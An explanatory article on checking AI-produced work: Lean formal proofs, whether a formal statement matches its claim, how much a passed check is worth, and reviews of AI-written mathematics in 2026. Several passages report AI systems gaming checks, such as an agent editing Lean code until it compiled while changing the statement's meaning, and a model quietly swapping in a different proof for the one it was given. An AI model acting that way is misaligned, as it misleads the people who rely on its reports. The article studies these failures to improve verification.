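# Checking whether AI outputs are correct in scientific research and in running organisations

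## What a check on an AI's output can establish

Checking an AI system's output means finding out whether it is correct before anyone relies on it. The output may be a mathematical proof, a computer program, the result of a scientific study or a decision about what a shop should order. People have long checked one another's work in these fields through refereeing, testing, replication and audit, but AI increases the amount of work to be checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics manuscripts together. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, point out that human referees could not read such a release in any reasonable time. They expect software to do most of the checking, if it is done at all. It is therefore important to know how much a passed check establishes.

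### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues distinguish three objects in every check. The *claim* is what the AI or its user says is true or right, in ordinary words, formulas or figures. The *artefact* is the thing somebody runs the check on, such as a formal theorem, a program, a statistical script or the record of a decision. The *verdict* is the result of running the check on the artefact, such as "proof accepted" or "all tests passed". A check can fail because the artefact does not accurately represent the claim, or because the verdict is wrong about the artefact.

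Mathematics has the strictest checks and so shows the difference most clearly. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave it to software called a *proof assistant*. They write theorems and proofs as code, and the software checks every step. A small core program, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects the finished proof. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can build on.

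An artefact is *faithful* when it states the same thing as the claim. Fermat's Last Theorem says that for any whole number *n* of 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the software, gives a Lean version that looks right and compiles without errors but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would be found, because the kernel would reject any attempted proof. An artefact that is true but narrower than the claim causes more trouble, because the kernel accepts its proof. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily suppose so.

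Sometimes a claim has more than one meaning. Eigner and colleagues ran three mathematical tools on the sentence "The largest value of *f*(*x*) = *x e*⁻ˣ on [0, ∞) is 0.37". The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.36788, so the sentence is false if 0.37 means exactly 37/100 but true if it means a number rounded to two decimal places. Lean confirmed both results, but neither proof could show which meaning the writer intended.

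The other failure is a verdict that is wrong about the artefact. A bug in the checking program may let a bad proof through, a numerical tool may miss a difference smaller than its tolerance, and a reviewer may overlook a mistake. A check can also fail to pass a good artefact. In the same trial, the numerical software MATLAB returned "Unable to prove" when asked directly whether 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*, although the statement is true. Proof assistants rarely accept a bad proof. *Automation and Validation*, a post on the blog of the applied mathematician John D. Cook, says it is far more likely that the user is trying to prove the wrong thing than that the prover has failed. Weaker checks give no such assurance, and with them both failures can happen at once.

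### Meeting a specification and having the right one

For a program, the equivalent of the formal theorem is a *specification*, a precise statement of what an output must satisfy to count as correct. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of sorting a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order, and a verifier proves that the program meets it on every possible input. But a useless program that always returns an empty list would also pass, because an empty list has no items to be out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The verifier can't detect this omission because it isn't given the original request.

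A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Whether the specification was the right one depends on what people wanted and how the world is. Cook's post describes aircraft collision-avoidance software that he looked into while working for Amazon's drone programme. The formally verified version came with a guarantee for two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Cook remarks that the software would be unnecessary if everything flew so precisely.

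Having an expert approve the specification helps, but does not guarantee that it matches the requirement. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical work, distinguishes approval from a match. It defines the specification-fidelity residual as the probability that an accepted artefact satisfies the specification but misses the requirement. The residual can disappear when the requirement was formal from the start, as with a standard that fixes the layout of a data file. For a requirement in ordinary language, tests and independent rewriting can reduce the residual, but the framework does not treat them as proof of a match.

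A claim is *formalisable* if someone can state it so precisely that a computer can check whether an output meets it. For example, "this list is sorted" is formalisable, but "this obituary is fair" is not, at least not in a way that captures what people mean by "fair". Some claims can be formalised only with a lot of work. When Xena published its post, more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib were needed just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

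*Ground truth* is the right answer, known independently of the system being checked. It differs from a specification: a teacher with an answer key has ground truth but may have no specification, while a programmer may have a perfect specification without any example of a correct output.

### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it. Without that difference, checking would be hopeless at the scale of OpenAI's release. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, calls the difference the asymmetry of verification and includes sudoku and crossword puzzles among the examples. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), also on Cook's blog, gives the extreme example of multiplying two very large prime numbers and asking someone else to recover them from the product. The two factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit number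 from a public list of challenges, were announced on the Caramba research group's website in 2020. Finding them took roughly 2,700 core-years, the equivalent of one processor core running for 2,700 years. Anyone with a laptop can multiply the factors and compare the result with RSA-250 in a fraction of a second.

Checking an answer and producing one differ in how much searching they take. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training AI where no exact check exists, observes that any checker can become a producer by proposing candidates one after another, testing each, and keeping the first that passes. Factoring a 250-digit number this way would take longer than anyone has. The question computer scientists call P versus NP is, roughly, whether a cleverer method can always avoid the search.

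When an answer alone is hard to check, its producer can sometimes supply a *certificate*, extra evidence that makes the check quick. Some optimisation programs output the best plan they have found along with a certificate that no better plan exists, so a phone can confirm the work of a large computer. Certificates suit AI well because nobody has to trust the system that found the answer. Eigner and colleagues write that an error in the untrusted finder can make a check fail, but cannot make a sound checker accept a false statement.

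On some tasks, the advantage of checking an answer over producing one shrinks or reverses. One reason is that a task may have many right answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests that this makes a right answer easier to produce, while defining exactly which answers are right may be hard. Another reason is that someone must first specify what counts as correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking is easy only once that specification exists, and that writing it means producing something from scratch. Anything the writer leaves out then distorts every check that uses the specification.

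A company's five-year strategy is hard to check for two reasons. Very many different strategies might be acceptable, and no one can list beforehand the features that separate them from the bad ones. Testing a strategy directly also takes five years, during which the market changes and the company tries only one of its options. An AI system can write a plausible strategy in minutes, but until the five years are over, the company has only people's opinions of the document. Selecting a strategy based on these opinions does not guarantee a correct one, but it has some value. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selecting outputs with an approximate judge raises their expected quality.

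### How much a pass is worth

The worth of a pass depends on the check and also on what goes into it. Let *p* be the share of an AI's outputs that are correct, *s* the share of correct outputs that pass, and *f* the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong outputs that pass. The chance that a passed output is correct is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule, which here divides the number of correct outputs that pass the check by the number of all outputs that pass. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves it for checks of any kind, from proof checkers to test suites.

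Suppose an AI working on hard problems is right 5% of the time, and a check passes 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are correct, and 45 of those pass. Of the 950 wrong outputs, 47.5 pass on average. The chance that a passed output is correct is therefore 45 in 92.5, or about 49%. The check catches 95% of errors, but just over half of the outputs that pass are still wrong because the AI makes so many errors. If the AI were right half the time, an output that passed the same check would have about a 95% chance of being correct.

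If *f* is lowered to 0.1% for the weaker AI, about one wrong output passes alongside the 45 correct ones, so a passed output has a 98% chance of being correct. At *f* = 0, every passed output is correct, however rarely the AI is right, as long as it is sometimes right. A low *s* then only means that more correct outputs are rejected. This is why an AI that fails nineteen times out of twenty can still be useful when a proof assistant checks its outputs.

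A check with a noticeable *f* is unreliable when the AI can keep trying. Aksu gives the chance that at least one of *T* independent attempts passes as 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ, where *q* is the chance that a single attempt passes. Suppose the AI cannot solve a problem and submits fifty independent attempts to a check with *f* = 5%. The chance that at least one passes is about 92%, and any answer that passes will be wrong.

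A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Each pass then multiplies the odds of correctness by *s*/*f*, which is 18 in the example. One pass raises the odds from 1:19 to 18:19, a 49% probability, and a second pass from a check of the same quality raises them to about 17:1, or 94%. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 49%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) stresses that repeated calls to an AI checker about the same output are not independent. Taking a majority vote among them can even make a pass weaker evidence of correctness, if it raises the rate of false acceptances by a larger factor than the rate of true ones.

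The producer and the checker can also make the same mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models grade answers to puzzles, mathematics problems and knowledge questions. Among 21 of these models, the better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or models from their own family had written, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The models are old by the standards of late 2026 and the size of the effect may have changed, but a false acceptance rate measured on one producer's errors need not hold for another's.

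"Correct" in the formula has to refer to the claim, so an unfaithful artefact counts against the check even when the kernel is flawless. If one accepted artefact in fifty meets a specification that misses the requirement, at least 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, and improving the kernel won't change that. Measuring *f* also requires ground truth, because it needs a collection of outputs already known to be wrong. Lu and colleagues chose tasks with known answers for this reason. Nobody has such a collection for a five-year strategy, so any value of *f* there is a guess.

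The kinds of check differ in what a pass establishes and in how much the user has to take on trust.

| Kind of check | What a pass establishes | What the user must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement is faithful to the claim, and the kernel is sound |
| Software test | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Those inputs represent the ones it will meet, and the expected results are right |
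| Experiment | The data agree with the claim under the chosen analysis | The measurements and the analysis are sound, and the result holds beyond this sample |
| Expert or AI judgement | A reviewer found the output acceptable | The reviewer would have recognised a serious error, and does not share the producer's blind spots |
| Observed outcome of a decision | A good result followed the decision | The decision caused it, and another choice would not have done better |

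As of December 2026, AI systems produce work that needs all of these checks. They write hundreds of mathematical proofs, and proof assistants can check very long ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies as correct a proof that Levent Alpöge released as 17 million lines of code. AI systems also do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies and run small shops in trials.

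## Making sure that what was checked is what was claimed

An artefact can compile, look right and pass its check while misstating the claim it was meant to express. In January 2026, the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a formal version of an inequality for a Lean project on prime numbers. Tao (2026) explains in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, a message to the other contributors, that the inequality contained the term *n*^(3/2). Lean discards the remainder when it divides natural numbers, so 3/2 became 1 and the term became *n*. By his own account, Tao did not review the code carefully enough. AlphaProof, an AI theorem prover, quickly proved the altered inequality. Someone later spotted the mistake, and Tao approved a corrected statement and discarded the proof.

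Tao says a person writing the proof might have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy. He also expected the project to find the error eventually, because the altered inequality would have caused trouble as soon as somebody tried to use it. That safeguard protects only intermediate results, because no later step uses the final theorem. Someone has to compare the final theorem's statement with the claim directly.

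### Six steps for comparing an artefact with its claim

Eigner and colleagues turn this comparison into a procedure. Its main steps, in order, are:

1. Freeze the claims. Copy out each claim word for word before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly replace it with an easier one. Scientists who preregister a study fix their hypotheses in advance for a similar reason.
2. List the possible readings. "Natural number" may or may not include 0, and a printed decimal may be exact or rounded. For routine cases a published rule picks the reading in advance, so the choice can't depend on which reading turns out easier to prove.
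3. Split any ambiguity that matters. An ambiguity matters if the claim could be true on one reading and false on another. Both readings then go forward as separate claims.
4. Write each artefact afresh from the frozen claim. When several tools check one claim, nobody should translate one tool's code into another's. A misreading would travel with the code, and the tools would agree only because they shared it.
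5. Read each artefact back in plain words. The sentence has to be literal, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", so that a reader can lay it beside the claim.
6. Change one hypothesis, constant or data item at a time and rerun the check. If the check still passes after a change that should have mattered, the artefact never used that item.

The last step is a separate audit. The auditor, who may be a person or an AI, sees only the frozen claim, the source document and the finished artefacts. The auditor doesn't see the reasoning of whoever wrote the artefacts, so that it can't be used as evidence for them. For each claim, the auditor proposes one of five labels: the artefact is faithful, it proves the claim by a different argument, it states something else, its faithfulness is undecided, or a faithful attempt at a proof failed. If several labels fit, the worst one applies.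 A changed statement ranks worst because readers would mistake it for an answer to the original question.

A person states the claims at the start, reviews the readings, decides what to do about each mismatch and accepts or rejects the final labels. The AI needs that person's permission to add a hypothesis, weaken a tolerance or repair the author's argument. Eigner and colleagues include this rule because AI agents make many such small decisions in their working notes, which most users never open.

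### The procedure on a small example

On 21 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the first five steps for Eigner and colleagues on two claims. One was that the largest value of *x e*⁻ˣ on [0, ∞) is 0.37, which is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Claude therefore split it into the claim that the maximum is exactly 37/100 and the claim that it lies between 0.365 and 0.375, the range that rounds to 0.37.

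For every real number *t*, *e*ᵗ is at least 1 + *t*. Putting *t* = *x* − 1 gives *e*ˣ⁻¹ ≥ *x*, and multiplying both sides by *e*⁻ˣ gives *x e*⁻ˣ ≤ 1/*e*. At *x* = 1 the two sides are equal, so the maximum of *x e*⁻ˣ is exactly 1/*e*. This is about 0.368, which rounds to 0.37 but does not equal 37/100.

The Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic algebra, reached the same conclusions as Lean on both readings. MATLAB found the point *x* = 1 and the value 1/*e* there, but couldn't prove that the function never exceeds that value, so its result was recorded as inconclusive for both readings. If the sentence was meant to give an exact value, the paper should print 1/*e*.

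Reading back revealed a gap in the check of the other claim, that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. After MATLAB failed on the direct question, the AI wrote *n* as 6*k* + *r* and had MATLAB check the cases *r* = 0 to 5. The argument is sound, but the statement that these six cases cover every *n* appeared only in a code comment, which MATLAB does not check. The match between MATLAB's artefact and the claim was therefore marked as partial.

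Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on these claims, but the example shows how changing a hypothesis would expose a careless artefact. Suppose the artefact proved only that 1/*e* lies between 0.365 and 0.375. If [0, ∞) were replaced with [2, ∞), the maximum would be 2/*e*², or about 0.27. A faithful artefact would then fail, but the careless one would still pass because it contains neither the function nor the interval.

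The same steps apply to statistics. The claim "group B scores higher than group A" doesn't name a test, so the procedure runs both a standard test and one based on ranks. An AI writes all the code for two separate statistical systems, one in Python and one in R, before either runs. It then compares their results number by number. If they agree, the calculation is right for those data and that plan, but the plan may still be the wrong analysis.

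All this is a proposal demonstrated on two claims, and nobody has yet measured how many mismatches it catches or how much time it takes. One AI wrote all three mathematical versions and read them back, so it could have made the same misreading three times. Eigner and colleagues accept that a claim misread this way would look clean in the records, and that only a person who knew what the author meant would notice.

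### A proved theorem beside an unchecked argument

A formal proof can establish that a result is true as long as its formal statement matches the claim. To show that the written proof is right, the formal proof also has to follow the written argument.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how easily an AI can return a proof that passes a formal check but is not the proof it was given. They took the true statement that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1 and wrote a wrong proof of it. The proof relied on factoring *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. At *x* = 0 this product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. The right factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to write the wrong proof in Lean. The model found the right factorisation and returned a correct proof, which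 Lean accepted. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

The model can also replace a correct argument with a different one. Bastounis and colleagues gave it a correct proof that the trace of *A*² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative when *A* is a real symmetric matrix. Their proof first rewrote *A* in diagonal form. The model's Lean version instead used the symmetry of *A* to write the trace directly as a sum of squares.

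These substitutions follow from how an AI usually produces a formal proof. It revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the given theorem, and no step compares the code with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the AI has to find a different one to succeed.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down after a finite time. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls it a milestone in the history of mathematics. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, which it described as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and here too found places where they differ.

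One is an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the paper. It concerns a smooth function *F* on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. The operator *N* takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction, and *N*⁻¹ undoes it. Write ‖*G*‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*. The two versions, with constants *C* and *K* that may depend on *m*, are:

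- in the paper, ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- in the Lean code, ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

To control *m* derivatives of the result, the paper needs *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* and the Lean code needs *m* + 5. The difference comes from a sum over the waves of different frequencies *k* that make up *F*. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can enlarge it by up to about |*k*|ᵐ. If *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴, so the enlarged waves have size at most about 1/|*k*|³, and in two dimensions the sum of these terms is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with terms of size about 1/|*k*|⁴, so it needs one more derivative of *F*, which makes its estimate weaker.

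A second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions coincide. The paper states the bound in terms of the size of the difference between their velocities. The bound in the Lean code also involves how steeply that difference varies in space, because the Lean proof does the calculation differently. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare and show that the Lean bound can't simply replace the paper's.

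Neither mismatch casts doubt on the main result. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the Lean theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. They object to using the Lean proof as a certificate for the paper. A mathematician who wants to know whether solutions can break down can rely on Lean, but one who wants to reuse the estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives has to check the paper's own argument, because Lean has verified only the version with *m* + 5.

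### Why no program can settle every ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate mathematics faithfully. Their argument begins with an ordinary-looking passage from an imaginary textbook. The textbook's author takes a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients and defines *n*₀ as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n*₀ + 1) and notes that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

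The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *n*₀ exists. It doesn't exist for *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, since *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is always a solution. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark in that case, but Bastounis and colleagues give a Lean version that compiles. It uses a Mathlib function that returns the smallest number in a set, or 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets *n*₀ to 0 and *r* to 1 without any warning, and proves an identity about a number that the author never defined. Eigner and colleagues search for default values of this kind in their audit.

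The general question is whether a program can tell, for every polynomial, whether *n*₀ exists. It resembles the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will eventually stop on a particular input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case. A later theorem links halting to polynomials. For any program there is a polynomial *p*, with nine unknowns *x*₁ to *x*₉, such that the equation for *n* has a solution exactly when the program stops on input *n*. So *n*₀ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding whether there is such an input is harder than the halting problem. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem instantly would get some cases wrong or never answer them. Bastounis and colleagues build harder versions by adding conditions to the definition of *n*₀, and there is no upper limit to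 how hard these can be.

The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is never wrong. Its proof uses definitions built for the purpose, and doesn't show that ordinary papers contain such definitions. A translator can also avoid the problem by answering "undecided", or by adding the existence of *n*₀ to the formal statement as an assumption for the author to confirm. Measuring how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary mathematics requires experiments.

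### How often AI translations change the meaning

One large attempt went badly. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and other AI systems had done most of the checking that the Lean matched the textbooks' meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the work. Meta had reported 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but one reader could not find any without a fatal error. Another reader found that in the algebraic geometry material the AI had succeeded only on results that Mathlib already contained. These comments cover only parts of the project, and nobody has published an error rate for the whole.

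In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a smaller scale. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis, and asked eight AI systems to write each one in Lean without proving it. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

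The best of the eight was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib, ask another model for drafts and see Lean's error messages. Its code compiled for 198 statements, or 87.2%, but the two judges accepted only 131, or 57.7%. Three human reviewers then examined the 67 translations that had compiled but been rejected, and a majority found 54 of them wrong and 13 faithful. In a separate sample of 70 accepted translations, an expert agreed with the judges on 67. For this agent, the judges were usually right, more often when they accepted a translation than when they rejected one.

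In one of the 54, a small slip in the translation turned a true statement into a false one. The textbook says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The author assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Mathlib defines an inverse for every matrix, using the zero matrix where no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the translation but does not contain the identity. One of the three reviewers still gave the translation 10 out of 10, while the others gave it 5 and 2.

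Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 write more translations that compiled, but the judges rejected many of them. Without any tools, it wrote 54 that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. When it could see the error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. The agent kept fixing its code until Lean reported no errors, and often changed the meaning in the process. Long runs were a warning sign, since the share of accepted translations among runs with error messages fell from 82.9% for those of one or two steps to 11.5% for those of 19 to 24.

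Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. The models' code compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations for 83.3% of the statements. Under the same conditions, it had accepted 20.7% of its own translations. A further review of the two models' 54 compiled translations that GPT-5.2 rejected counted only 4 as real errors. The review attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by the judge and 11 to faults in the textbook statements, and could not separate these two causes in the other 7.

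The figure of 4 calls for some caution. Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of that review, partly on its own work, and GPT-6.1 Sol did the second. On earlier translations that people had already labelled, the same review found 47 of 57 errors. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. But part of the result doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine pairs of translations that Lean proved equivalent, GPT-5.2 graded the two translations differently. In another case it gave 10 to one translation and 2 to an almost identical one.

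Bayes' rule, which gave the worth of a pass, also explains why the rejections became so unreliable. With *p*, *s* and *f* as before, now applied to compiled translations and the judge, the chance that a rejected translation is really wrong is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *s*))

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of those it rejects are unfaithful. If only 1% are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%, because the judge also rejects a tenth of the faithful translations, which now make up 99% of the total. As AI translators improve, if the judge does not improve too, a team that sends every rejected translation back for rewriting will mostly be rewriting faithful ones.

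These results come from undergraduate and first-year graduate mathematics, where Mathlib already contains most of the definitions. In new research, the AI may also have to write the definitions that the theorem uses, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means.

### The Yang–Mills review

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory is such a case. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI proved that a quantum version of it exists, meaning mathematicians can define it rigorously. OpenAI gave the proof to five outside physicists, who had not asked for it, before publishing it. David Gross chaired the group, according to the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*.

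On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in their second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also comparing the code with the informal proof, which ran to 1,147 pages according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. Many mathematicians objected to the proof being kept secret. On 9 November the committee announced that it would put the Lean proof online the next day, though part was still missing, according to Lausson (2026) in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.

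Douglas and colleagues reported their findings in their fourth statement, on 25 November. A computer had settled whether the proof was valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first it wasn't quite, because the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

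The theorem that OpenAI had chosen as its test was too weak, but the theory it had constructed turned out to meet the stricter one as well. When a statement is too weak, the claim remains unproved, though not necessarily false, until someone writes a stricter statement and the work passes. Writing the stricter statement here took people who knew which properties distinguish Yang–Mills theory from other theories.

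The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. No proof assistant checks for that.

Douglas and colleagues concluded that reviewers should hold results like this for a short, fixed period and then publish them with an account of what they establish. But they also thought that the physics community should set such a policy, rather than a committee setting its own. Until the community decides, they will release material without delay. On 25 November they published everything else that OpenAI had sent them, marked as unassessed, along with the problems they already knew of. A reader who finds a proof on the committee's site therefore has to check its label before assuming the committee has approved it.

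### The October 2026 manuscripts

The Yang–Mills review took five specialists several weeks. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI had released hundreds of results without a comparable review of each. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Reports of the release give different totals, mostly for simple reasons. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day, which leaves the 719 manuscripts in 372 families that Eigner and colleagues count. Headlines about "nearly 400" results refer to the 372 problems.

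The share with Lean proofs is easier to misread. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives it as 42%, directly after describing the 372 problems, so a reader could take it as a share of those problems, which would be only about 156. It is a share of the manuscripts, since *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026) gives 300 main results with Lean proofs out of 719 manuscripts. Xena's post gives 290 results with Lean code. The difference may be because OpenAI had said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

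Saying that the model "solved 372 open problems" is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems in all.

A single sign error caused the three withdrawals. It broke an argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on a construction from that manuscript. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at the frontier of mathematics. The withdrawals and repairs affect 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%. But this counts only the errors that people found in four days, and the true number may be much higher. OpenAI warned in the repository that some results without formal proofs "could have issues".

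The results with formal proofs needed more checking too. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena's count gives a partial answer. Excluding the 38 or so pieces of code that miss the paper's main theorem leaves about 250, roughly a third of all the manuscripts.

The work of checking a statement varies widely and has little to do with the length of the proof. One of the most important papers in the release takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so a mathematician who knows Lean can compare it with the claim in minutes. Another paper, of 62 pages, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation,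 whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. A reader has to check both results before trusting the proof, since an error in either could invalidate it, as the sign error did for two of the withdrawn papers.

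## Checking a proof by machine

Once a formal statement matches the claim, software can do the rest of the check mechanically, and its user doesn't need to understand the mathematics.

### How Lean accepts a proof

Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, and reject a program that supplies text where it needs a number. Lean treats mathematical statements as types too. An object whose type is a particular statement is a proof of that statement, so checking a proof means checking that an object has the right type. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

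```
theorem flip_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The code means "Let *p* and *q* be any two statements, and let *h* be a proof of '*p* and *q*'. Then '*q* and *p*' is true. To prove it, take the second part of *h* and then the first." The assumptions are in round brackets, and the proof comes after the sign `:=`. A proof of "*p* and *q*" is a pair, with a proof of *p* first and a proof of *q* second. The kernel checks that the new pair has the proof of *q* first and the proof of *p* second. If an AI wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the kernel would reject the theorem because the pair would have a proof of *p* in the place of a proof of *q*.

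A proof of "if *p* then *q*" is a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes any number and returns a proof that that number has the property.

Hardly anyone writes out a long proof in this form. People and AI systems write short commands, such as "simplify this equation", and Lean runs them to build the full proof object. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes the part of Lean that builds the object as "untrusted by design". The kernel checks the finished object itself, so neither bugs in that part nor the AI's mistakes can get a bad proof accepted.

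Every proof rests on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: objects that count as equivalent, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, become equal when grouped together.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any collection that is not empty.

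Anyone can declare a further axiom, but a theorem that uses it is then only as reliable as that axiom.

In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. It lets people lay out a long argument and fill in the gaps later, and Lean compiles the file with a warning. `sorry` uses an axiom named `sorryAx`, which Lean accepts as a proof of any statement. Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted, even if an earlier theorem it relies on still contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems, including `sorryAx`. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, no part of the proof relies on `sorry`.

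### Four questions about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had produced with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files of Lean code with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge added a four-page note but no paper. He had also drafted a prose version with Claude, which ran past 250,000 pages, and chose not to publish it.

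Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted on Xena four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four within a day of the release.

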